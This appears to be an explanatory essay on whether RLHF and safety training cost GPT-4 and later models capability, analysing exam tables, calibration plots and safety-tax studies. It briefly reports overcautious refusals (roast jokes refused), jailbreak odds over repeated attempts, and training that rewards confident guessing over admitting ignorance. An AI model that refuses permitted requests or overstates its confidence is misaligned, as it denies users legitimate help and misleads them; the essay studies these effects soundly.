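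Barnett and MIRI partly meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked, while MIRI meant something closer to what people would endorse after ideal reflection. GPT-4 is good evidence that a model can supply the first, but much weaker evidence about the second.

Soares also denied that he was reinterpreting his views after the fact. He recalled predicting around 2021 that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. One reader replied that GPT-3 was already out by then, whereas Barnett was comparing 2023 with expectations from 2007. Barnett wrote a year later that he had phrased the post carelessly but stood by it.

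### The questions in dispute

Part of the disagreement about GPT-4 is over whether the exam comparison could have detected a loss of ability. Optimists treat the nearly unchanged average score as evidence that RLHF did little damage, but an exam can reveal damage only to the abilities it tests. A participant in the Barnett debate said that RLHF had apparently broken GPT's ability to play chess, which no school exam would show.

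It is also unclear whether the loss of calibration is inherent. Hu and colleagues found it in every model they tested and wrote that it appears inherent in current methods. But a blend of the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, weighted 70% toward the post-trained version, scored 33.0% on GPQA, higher than either original. Its ECE was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the post-trained model, so good calibration and accuracy can evidently coexist. However, blending also weakens instruction-following and brings back some toxicity, so the conflict between calibration and alignment may remain.

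The two sides also read the refusal figures differently. A fall in responses to disallowed requests could reflect a general disposition to avoid harm or a learned reaction to familiar kinds of prompt, and only tests on unfamiliar prompts can show which. Some refusals may also not count as successes. Mowshowitz noted that the system card's examples of misleading content included jokes for a roast, which GPT-4-early wrote and GPT-4-launch refused to write, though he saw no disinformation in them. He was happier with the change in how the model handled a request for cheap cigarettes, which the early version refused and the later one answered with useful suggestions and a health warning.

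The last question is whether to judge a model by its typical behavior or its worst. If a jailbreak has an independent 1% chance of working on each attempt, a casual user will probably never see it succeed, but someone who makes 500 attempts has a more than 99% chance of at least one success. The typical answer matters a great deal for everyday medical questions, but one successful jailbreak may be enough to cause disaster if it produces instructions that could help someone kill thousands of people.

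## Exam scores before and after RLHF

OpenAI's main evidence that post-training left GPT-4's abilities intact is a table in an appendix to the technical report, which lists the base and post-trained models' scores on 28 sets of multiple-choice questions. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. OpenAI inferred that post-training "does not substantially alter base model capability".

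Fifteen of the sets come from Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. The others come from the LSAT, SAT and GRE admissions tests, two mathematics contests (AMC 10 and AMC 12), a chemistry olympiad, a self-assessment program for doctors (MKSAP) and three exams for sommeliers. The bar exam, which produced GPT-4's best-known exam result, is not among them, so there is no published base-model score for it.

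### How OpenAI ran the test

Given only an exam question, a base model may write another question instead of answering, so OpenAI started each prompt with worked problems from a similar exam. The art history prompt has five, each with a question, its options, a paragraph of explanation and finally the letter of the answer. The new question came after these examples, and the model then wrote its own explanation at a temperature of 0.3, which allows a little randomness in word choice.

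For most runs, OpenAI took the model's answer from its explanation, but for others it had the model pick a letter in a separate step afterwards. OpenAI attributed this inconsistency to a code mismatch it noticed only later, and believed the effect was minimal. But it used the separate step for GPT-4's text-only runs of AP Chemistry, the chemistry olympiad and the GRE, which had three of the four largest gains after post-training. OpenAI did not say how it obtained the base model's letters on those exams. If it took them from the explanations, some of the gain could come from the separate step, which makes a model choose a letter even when its explanation doesn't reach an answer.

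OpenAI acquired most exams in pairs. It adjusted its method on one exam from each pair and ran the other once for the score, to avoid fitting the prompts to the scored exam.

The worked examples show the base model what kind of text to produce, which removes most of the advantage that post-training gives a model in following instructions. The comparison is therefore a reasonable test of whether GPT-4 lost knowledge or skills during post-training, but it is a poor measure of how useful either version would be to someone who just types in a question.

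### What the 28 scores show

The similar averages conceal large changes on individual exams.

| Question set | Questions | Base model | Post-trained model | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | +8 |
| AMC 12 | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% | +3 |
| Chemistry olympiad | 60 | 51.7% | 63.3% | +7 |
| Advanced Sommelier | 385 | 74.8% | 77.1% | +9 |
| AP US Government | 55 | 85.5% | 83.6% | −1 |
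| MKSAP | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | −34 |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% | −4 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | −4 |

OpenAI gave no measure of uncertainty for the averages. The statistics below and the last column above are new calculations from OpenAI's published percentages and question counts.

Scores rose on 13 sets and fell on 15, and the typical set moved by 5.5 points in one direction or the other. The mean change is 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 6.8 across the 28 sets. That gives a 95% confidence interval of

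$$0.3 \pm 2.05 \times \frac{6.8}{\sqrt{28}}$$

or roughly −2.3 to +2.9 points. An average loss of five points on exams like these would be hard to square with the data, but a loss of two points would not, and neither would a gain of two. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the formula treats the sets as independent and several of them cover the same subject.

OpenAI's average weights every set equally, so the 25 questions of AMC 12 count as much as the 1,080 of MKSAP. If every question is weighted equally instead, the base model gets 2,604 of 3,338 right and the post-trained model gets 2,597, or about 78.0% and 77.8%. The post-trained model's small lead in OpenAI's average becomes a small lead for the base model, but only because of MKSAP, which supplies almost a third of the questions. Without MKSAP, the post-trained model would lead by 27 answers, or 1.2 percentage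 points.

It is harder to say whether the changes on individual exams are real, because each model wrote its explanations with some randomness and a second run would give a slightly different score. The report allows a rough check of how much scores vary between runs. The post-trained scores in the comparison match those OpenAI reported for GPT-4 without images, and another table gives scores for the version that could see images. On exams that contain no images, any difference between the two versions' scores should come from rerunning the test.

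There are nine such sets. Six have identical scores in both tables, probably because OpenAI used the same run twice. The other three differ by 1.0 points (AP Psychology), 2.2 points (AP English Language) and 3.6 points (AP English Literature), or one or two questions each. Seventeen of the 28 before-and-after changes are larger than 3.6 points, so rerunning may not explain all of them, though three comparisons are very few to judge by.

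A single exam result is easy to overinterpret. On AP Microeconomics, the post-trained model scored 23 out of 30 and the base model scored 27. When OpenAI also gave the post-trained model the images, it scored 27 too, so it had evidently not lost its knowledge of microeconomics, whatever caused the lower score.

The net gain of eight questions in AP Chemistry is also hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the two versions' answers to individual questions. If the versions disagreed on only eight questions and the post-trained model was right on all eight, chance would produce a split that lopsided less than 1% of the time. If they disagreed on 20 and the post-trained model was right on 14 and wrong on six, chance would produce a split that lopsided about 11% of the time. With 28 sets of questions, one or two should also look impressive by luck alone.

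There are some hints of a pattern by subject. After RLHF, scores rose on both chemistry tests, from a combined 66 correct answers out of 120 to 81, and fell on both economics tests, from a combined 52 out of 60 to 46. Scores on all three sommelier exams rose slightly. However, these groupings were picked out after seeing the results, and the chemistry runs are among those with the separate step for choosing a letter.

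Some readers in 2023 were particularly interested in the nine-point fall in calculus, since mathematics was a likely place for RLHF to do damage. Even if the fall is real, GPT-4 may not have lost the ability. Post-training might have changed how the model writes explanations, making it less likely to use a method it still has. Briefly training the model further on calculus problems could help show whether the ability was lost or just used less, because a model usually recovers a dormant skill much faster than it learns a new one.

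Contamination is a smaller concern. Many exam questions appeared in GPT-4's pre-training data, including 39% of the LSAT questions and 82% of the multiple-choice questions in AP English Literature. Both versions had the same pre-training, so this overlap gives neither an obvious advantage, although answering a memorized question is weak evidence of reasoning. OpenAI did not check the post-training data for exam questions, but thought it unlikely to contain any because it was much smaller.

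### What the exams left out

The comparison covers only multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 also wrote essays and other free responses for many of the exams, but OpenAI did not publish base-model scores for them. It explained that its method of collecting free responses probably favored a model that could follow instructions, which would have made the comparison unfair.

The GPT-4 technical report also doesn't compare the base and post-trained models on programming. OpenAI tested the post-trained model on Codeforces and LeetCode problems but reported no base-model results for them. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, it reported only the base model's score, 67.0%.

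The GPT-4 technical report also gives only base-model scores for the other headline benchmarks, such as MMLU and the grade-school mathematics test GSM-8K. These benchmarks include HellaSwag and DROP, on which the base model scored 80.9. InstructGPT's scores on both had fallen after reinforcement learning, so testing the post-trained GPT-4 on them would have been the most direct way to find out whether OpenAI had solved that problem.

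The exams also could not detect the loss of variety that Hu and colleagues later found in other models. OpenAI sampled one explanation for each question and marked one letter, so a model that would repeat the same answer in nearly the same words every time scores as well as one that would approach the question in many ways. The difference is considerable for someone who wants twenty different ideas for a story. The exams did not test long tasks either, since explanations in the sample prompt were limited to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words.

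### Where post-training improved GPT-4

On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can avoid tempting falsehoods, OpenAI reported accuracy of around 60%, compared with 30% for an unnamed earlier version. This change is far larger than any in the exam averages. Testing on questions written after training would have shown whether any of the gain came from exposure to the test.

Much of the improvement could be real even if GPT-4 learned no new facts. Asked whether old dogs can learn new tricks, a base model tends to repeat the proverb that they can't, because it is a very likely continuation. Both the base and post-trained models may contain the information that old dogs can learn, but only the post-trained model has learned to give the answer a labeler would approve of. The post-trained GPT-4 still chose the tempting wrong answer to some questions. When asked for the surname of a rock singer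 called Elvis who was the son of an actor, it chose Presley instead of the correct answer, Perkins.

Labelers preferred GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 in 70.2% of comparisons, with a sampling margin of error of just over one percentage point. The lower figure against GPT-3.5 Turbo is well outside that margin, so the size of GPT-4's advantage depended heavily on which predecessor it was compared with. OpenAI also reported a 29-point improvement over GPT-3.5 in avoiding "closed-domain" hallucinations, such as summarizing an article with facts it does not contain. This improvement, like the preference figures, could reflect the new base model as much as the post-training.

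The gain on TruthfulQA is the only one of these that OpenAI measured on versions of GPT-4 itself. Together with the exam results, it suggests that post-training changed which answers the model tended to give much more than what the model knew.

### The unicorn drawings

Many people, however, took a well-known anecdote as proof that alignment was making GPT-4 less intelligent. Sébastien Bubeck, then a researcher at Microsoft, had GPT-4 draw a unicorn by writing code for a picture. As people have retold his account, the drawings improved while OpenAI was developing the model, then got worse once safety training began.

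*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, describes experiments with an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI was still developing, which differed from the one the public received. In an interview for Microsoft's *AI Frontiers*, Bubeck recalled the model's unicorn drawing as the moment he became convinced that it "really understood something". That explains why he would have paid attention to later drawings, but it doesn't establish that they got worse.

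The decline in the drawings is much weaker evidence than the exam table. The retellings don't give the number of drawings, the versions that produced them or any rule for scoring them. A language model's drawings can differ a lot from one attempt to the next, and successive versions of GPT-4 would have differed in more than their safety training. A fair test would take perhaps 100 drawings from each version, shuffle them and have people rate them without knowing which version produced each one.

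The decline, if real, would not contradict the exam results, because drawing with code takes both programming and a sense of how shapes fit together, and none of the 28 question sets tests that combination. The story is a plausible example of a loss the exams would have missed.

### Later experiments on forgetting

After GPT-4, researchers turned to open models, where they could control each stage of training. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) started with OpenLLaMA-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Then they applied a simple form of RLHF, in which the model generates several answers to a prompt and is trained on the one a reward model scores highest.

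Researchers compared a model after RLHF with the same model after its initial fine-tuning. This isolated the effect of RLHF, which OpenAI's comparison had combined with the effects of other training changes. As the reward rose, scores for translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined. A single measurement at the end of training, like OpenAI's, therefore can't show whether a model's scores peaked earlier.

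Lin and colleagues then tried a range of remedies, including stopping early and penalizing large changes to the model's weights. All of them reduced the forgetting, but they also gave up some of the reward. The best compromise came from averaging the weights of the two models, the kind of blending that Hu and colleagues later used:

$$\theta_{avg} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Here θ₀ is the model before RLHF, θ is the model after it, and α sets how much of each to keep. Mixing in pre-training text had worked well for InstructGPT, but it did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much pre-training text as RLHF data. Lin and colleagues suggested that this was because the sample still covered only about 0.01% of the pre-training data.

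The results also held for Mistral-7B, a larger model, and for other RLHF algorithms. But these models are all small, and Anthropic's researchers had found that RLHF harms small models' performance most, so the experiments don't show that GPT-4 lost the same abilities.

### Safety training and reasoning models

In late 2024, developers began releasing reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. This raised the question of the alignment tax again, because safety training might interfere with the long chains of reasoning that made these models good.

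Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Tax* on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built from the chat model Qwen-32B-instruct. They fine-tuned it for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One version used the DirectRefusal dataset, which puts a short, fixed passage of "thinking" before each refusal. Another used data from SafeChain, which contains long reasoning. They measured accuracy on AIME24 (competition mathematics), MATH500 (mathematics problems) and GPQA, and the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

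| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much more capable and much more willing to give harmful answers. DirectRefusal almost eliminated those answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it was trained from. SafeChain reduced reasoning ability far less, but it was also far less effective at preventing harmful answers. Its creators had reported that it could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

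Two other reasoning models built from the same chat model gave broadly similar results. On GPQA, DirectRefusal reduced the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 55.6% to 40.4% and that of LIMO-32B from 49.5% to 34.9%. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only one point. Huang and colleagues suspected that the drop was small because a related DeepSeek model had generated the SafeChain data, so the examples resembled the tested model's own output. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's accuracy by eight points and slightly raised its share of harmful answers, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

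These losses are much larger than the changes in GPT-4's average scores, but the training was also unusually crude. Every DirectRefusal example taught the model to think briefly and stop, which is the wrong thing to teach a model whose ability depends on thinking for a long time. Training a copy on equally brief answers to harmless questions would show how much of the damage came from the brevity and how much from the refusals. Developers of commercial models also don't usually finish by training on refusals alone. DeepSeek, for example, described R1's final training stage as improving helpfulness and harmlessness while refining reasoning.

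Later papers treat the loss as something to engineer away. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax with a formula that is useful for reading the older results. If *J(θ₀)* is a model's reasoning performance before safety training and *J(θ)* its performance afterwards, the tax is

$$\max\big(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big)$$

For s1.1-32B, the safety tax was 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 points with SafeChain. Nobody outside OpenAI can apply the formula to GPT-4 without a score from just before the safety training. If instruction training had raised GPT-4's exam average by three points and safety training had then lowered it by three, OpenAI's comparison would have shown no change despite a safety tax of three points.

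The method in *SAVeR²* teaches a model to reason about safety, then selects moderately difficult training examples and applies reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several other approaches, including one that keeps the parameters most important for reasoning frozen during safety training. It also cites evidence that shorter reasoning in the safety examples can give a better compromise between safety and reasoning, which suggests that brevity was not the only problem with DirectRefusal. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), methods of this kind reduce the tax, but a slight loss remains.

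Developers could also begin alignment earlier, during pre-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training text. When asked to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, the resulting base model chose the misaligned one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the extra documents. Average scores across seven capability benchmarks fell by at most four percentage points. Tice and colleagues call this loss minimal, and it is small relative to the change in behavior, but it is larger than the 2.3-point loss at the bottom of the confidence interval for GPT-4's exams, so alignment during pre-training can still reduce capabilities.

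### Predicting what people do

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, May 2026) found that post-training made models worse at predicting people's behavior, a loss that exams would not measure. The researchers assembled records of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They gave language models the transcript of each session and measured how much probability the model assigned to what the participant did next.

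To do well on this test, a model of human behavior has to allow for people's mistakes, whereas a model scores best on an exam by making none. In one experiment, participants saw strings of letters and pressed one key for real English words and another for invented ones. The participant in the published example saw "seaplane" and pressed the key for an invented word.

Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. Binz and colleagues measured the gap with Cohen's *d*, which divides a difference by the standard deviation. The gap averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, both below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small, but it has been growing. For instruction-trained Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.04 in version 2.5,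 0.13 in the third and 0.16 in version 3.5, even as the base models got better at predicting people.

Binz and colleagues found that the post-trained model's single most likely answer matched people's choices less often than the base model's did. The difference therefore can't be explained only by post-training making a model's answers less random while people remain erratic, since that should leave this match rate unchanged. They suggest that training for correct answers overwrites some of what the base model had absorbed about people's shortcuts and biases. This also counts against Zvi Mowshowitz's 2023 prediction that RLHF would give models more human biases. Earlier studies that Binz and colleagues cite found such biases in early language models, but the biases tended to disappear in newer models with more post-training.

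Whether this is a loss of capability depends on how the model is used. Accurate imitation of human error doesn't help someone asking for medical advice, but it does help a researcher simulate how patients or voters will respond. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from human experiments. It predicted people better than its base model even on tasks outside its training data, with an average improvement of 0.28. Further training can therefore improve or erode this ability, and the decline in ordinary assistants probably comes from what developers reward them for.

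## What the calibration plot measured and why training changed it

An exam score counts the questions a model answers correctly, regardless of how close it came to choosing another answer. OpenAI also published a calibration plot for GPT-4, which shows how the model divided probability among the options on multiple-choice questions. The plot changed clearly after post-training, while the average exam scores did not.

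### Calibration and expected calibration error

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain, about 20% of the days she gives a 20% chance, and so on for every probability she uses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from a 1982 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid.

Calibration is different from skill. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. A language model that gives 25% to each of four options is likewise calibrated but no help in choosing between them. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large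 collection of tests.

Poor calibration does the most harm when someone acts on the confidence scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of software that sorts customer-support messages. If it labels messages as billing questions with 0.94 confidence but is right only 70% of the time, any automatic step that relies on that score will fail much more often than its designers planned.

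To find the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort a model's answers into *M* bins by confidence and calculate

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here *N* is the total number of answers, |*B_m*| is the number in bin *m*, acc is the share of those answers that are right, and conf is the model's average confidence in them. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, which fall into three bins.

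| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 20 | 50% | 0 |
| 30 | 70% | 21 | 70% | 0 |
| 30 | 90% | 24 | 80% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03. The model's confidence is off by three percentage points on average, and all of the error is overconfidence in the top bin.

### The plot in OpenAI's report

OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so OpenAI could read off the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D where the answer should come, without asking the model how sure it was. OpenAI then sorted these probabilities into bins and plotted the share of correct options in each bin. A perfectly calibrated model's results would lie along a diagonal line.

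The base model's results lay close to the diagonal. OpenAI then tested the post-trained model on the same questions and found that post-training had significantly hurt calibration. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, reprinted the two panels and labeled them as before and after reinforcement learning. The comparison actually covers all of post-training.

Lettered answers make calibration much easier to measure. If a model has to write out its answer, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability even though they mean the same thing. A letter is a single token, so its probability is the probability of the whole answer. But calibration can depend on the format. Kadavath and colleagues found that Anthropic's largest base models were well calibrated when they could see lettered options, but much worse calibrated when the last option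 was replaced with "none of the above".

OpenAI's plot also includes the probabilities of all four options, not only the one the model rates most likely, which matters when comparing it with other results. If a model gives its top option 20 percentage points too much, it must give the other three a total of 20 points too little. The error averaged over all four options is then 10 points, half the error for the top option alone. Kadavath and colleagues also plotted all the options, but used only the most likely one to calculate expected calibration error (ECE).

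### Why pre-training produces calibrated probabilities

Pre-training minimizes log loss. For each token, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that on a certain kind of question the model gives its favorite answer a probability *p*, and that the favorite turns out to be right a share *q* of the time. With only two possible answers, the average loss is

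$$L(p)=-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

For a given accuracy, a model's average log loss is smallest when its confidence equals that accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Raising it to 99% would increase the loss to 1.85, because log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

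Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. The proof doesn't show that pre-training finds every such adjustment, so they also assume that pre-training leaves no easy improvements unused, which they consider plausible. Kalai and colleagues made a similar but simpler argument that if multiplying the probabilities of all outputs above some probability threshold by a constant factor would lower the loss, training hasn't yet reached a minimum. They noted that this gives a weaker guarantee than a low ECE, because it tests calibration at only one threshold.

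The same kind of loss doesn't always produce good calibration, though. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that newer classifiers made fewer errors than older ones but were worse calibrated. These networks typically trained on the same examples many times, and a network can keep lowering its loss on memorized examples by becoming more confident in its predictions for them. Language models train on most of their pre-training text only once or a few times, so they have much less opportunity to lower their loss this way.

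Log loss also rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. As Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) point out in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, pre-training prioritizes statistical probability over factual correctness. The difference is probably small on exam questions, because the letter printed after a question is usually the right answer. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration even on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, as long as the model could see the answer options.

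### Why training on rewards raises confidence

Reinforcement learning gives a model no comparable incentive to keep its probabilities calibrated. Paul Christiano argued that a helpful assistant should always give the more likely answer. If answer A is 70% likely to be right and answer B 30%, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a model that always says A earns 0.70 on average. A model that says A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time earns only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

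In practice, developers hold the model back from this extreme with a penalty for drifting, the β term in the InstructGPT formula. The average size of this drift is called the KL divergence, and according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, most RLHF systems still used a penalty of this kind in 2026. Without the extra term for pre-training text, the best possible model under such a penalty has a simple form, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, gives as

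$$\pi_{new}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{old}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The new probability of an output *y* is proportional to its old probability times exp(*r*/β), where *r* is its reward. Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers, the formula multiplies the old odds between them by exp(Δ*r*/β), where Δ*r* is the difference between their rewards.

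If the reward model scores the earlier 70% answer higher than the 30% answer by 1, and β is 0.5, multiplying the starting odds of 0.7 to 0.3 by exp(2), about 7.39, gives 5.17 to 0.3. The probability of the first answer therefore rises to about 94.5%. These numbers are only an illustration, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's rewards or the strength of any penalty.

The result depends heavily on β. With the same reward difference, a β of 2 would raise the favorite only to 79%, while a β of 0.1 would raise it above 99.99%. Some developers reset the penalty during training so that it measures drift from the latest version of the model instead of the original, which can have the same effect as lowering β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, *k* rounds of training with these resets are equivalent to dividing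 β by *k*. In the example, a second round would raise the favorite from 94.5% to 99.2%.

The formula describes where training would end if it ran perfectly, which PPO only approximates. The reward model also scores whole responses, usually at the end, while the penalty for drift applies to every token (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). GPT-4's training prompts were probably mostly ordinary requests, not exam questions with one-letter answers. If so, the change in the letter probabilities was a side effect of training on other kinds of text, and the formula can't predict its size.

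Direct evidence that reward training has this effect came in 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models that Anthropic had trained with RLHF and found them very poorly calibrated. They said this was "not surprising", because reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions toward whatever earns the most reward. OpenAI's finding about GPT-4 a year later was a second case of the same effect.

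Nakkiran and colleagues came closer to separating the stages of post-training. They compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning, and one after further training with direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced this method, which trains a model on pairs of ranked outputs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO is still a good test of the theory because its designers derived it from the formula above, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows.

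The base and supervised models were better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, since supervised fine-tuning uses log loss and DPO rewards preferred answers. Preference training is therefore the most likely cause of the change in GPT-4 too, although results from a small model trained with DPO are only indirect evidence about a large one trained with PPO.

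Very high confidence is common in OpenAI's later models. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o Mini both scored well short of perfect on MMLU, but *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reported that their raw confidence was 1.0 on 22.7% and 45.7% of the questions, respectively.

### How accuracy can stay the same

A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on which option it ranks first. If training gives more probability to the options already ranked first, the model chooses the same answers with more confidence. The table below applies the same reward difference and the same β to the 100 questions in the ECE example, assuming that the reward model always scores the option ranked first 1 point higher than every other option.

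| Answers in bin | Right answers | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 50% | 88.1% |
| 30 | 21 | 70% | 94.5% |
| 30 | 24 | 90% | 98.5% |

The model still gets 65 questions right, but its ECE has risen from 0.03 to 0.28. Most of the increase comes from the first bin, where the model's low confidence had matched its low accuracy.

The assumption about the rewards matters because if the reward model scored right answers higher than wrong ones, training would also raise accuracy, and some of the extra confidence would be justified. Rewards can also change which answer is most likely. In the 70–30 example, the less likely answer would become the more likely one if its reward were higher by more than about 0.42. If such changes corrected some answers and made others wrong, the average score could stay the same while scores on individual exams rose and fell, as GPT-4's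 did.

OpenAI sampled exam answers at a temperature of 0.3, which would have hidden much of any change in confidence anyway. A low temperature makes likely tokens even more likely, so a base model that gave two letters probabilities of 70% and 30% would have chosen the first about 94% of the time.

Changing the temperature is also the simplest way to show that calibration can change while accuracy stays the same. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that divides a classifier's raw scores by a single number, which changes its confidence but not its accuracy, because the options stay in the same order. A similar adjustment largely repaired the calibration of Anthropic's RLHF models, so their training seems mostly to have exaggerated existing differences between answers.

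The mechanism explains how post-training could make calibration worse while accuracy held steady, but OpenAI measured accuracy and calibration on different questions. It did not publish the post-trained model's accuracy on MMLU, so nobody outside the company can check whether accuracy held steady on the questions where calibration got worse.

### What the plot leaves out

OpenAI did not say which part of MMLU it used or how many questions fell into each bin, and the plot has no error bars. These omissions matter more for the base model's good result than for the post-trained model's bad one. If a bin held 100 answers with a true accuracy of 70%, chance alone would typically move the measured accuracy by three or four points. ECE adds up the size of each gap, ignoring its direction, so these errors don't cancel. With bins like that, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about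 0.04.

A single multiple-choice benchmark also can't show how well calibrated a model is on other tasks. Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration on open questions by asking a model each question 50 times, grouping the answers that meant the same thing, and treating the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately. When they reasoned step by step about mathematics problems, they were poorly calibrated even without post-training. On grade-school problems they were underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but often only narrowly ahead.

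Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by pointing out that a model can learn to match its confidence to its accuracy only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. On a hard mathematics problem it usually can't, because it needs the reasoning to work out the answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reported the opposite error in mathematics, where models were mostly overconfident and had ECEs above 0.3. These models became even more overconfident after reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check. The direction of the error seems to depend on the models, the problems and how researchers measure confidence, and researchers can't predict it from a plot of letter probabilities on MMLU.

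*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with its RLHF-trained chat version, and found that the chat model's answers depended more on how a question was phrased. Sharper probabilities could produce this effect. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the base model gives the first a probability of 52% under one phrasing and 48% under another. Multiplying the odds of whichever answer is ahead by 7.39 would raise that answer's probability to 89%, so rephrasing the question would switch the model from strongly favoring one answer to strongly favoring the other.

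People using ChatGPT see the model's text but not its letter probabilities. A model can express doubt in text with a number ("I'm 80% sure"), a hedge ("probably", "I think") or an admission that it doesn't know. It could give the letter A a probability of 94.5% and still write that it is only 60% sure, or have perfectly calibrated letter probabilities and sound certain of everything. OpenAI's plot didn't measure doubt expressed in text, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 sounded more confident after post-training.

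Training also affects stated confidence differently, because a confidence number that the model writes is part of the response. The reward model scores it, so RLHF will push it toward whatever labelers liked to read. In much of the training for reasoning models, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that a model then gets the same reward whether it is 51% or 99% confident. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) likewise attributes worse calibration to rewards that don't penalize guessing.

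Researchers therefore have to test stated confidence separately. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) did this by having models rate their confidence from 0 to 10. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), such ratings cluster on a few high values and largely stay there even when training explicitly rewards calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions are overconfident particularly when they assess their own answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that these models rate the same answer lower when it appears to come from the user.

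Whether a model answers "I don't know" depends partly on how developers score it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for that answer. On such a test, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. A developer who trains a model to do well on these benchmarks will teach it to guess, even if the probabilities it assigns to answer letters remain as well calibrated as those of the base GPT-4.

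## Whether the loss of calibration is lasting and how much it matters

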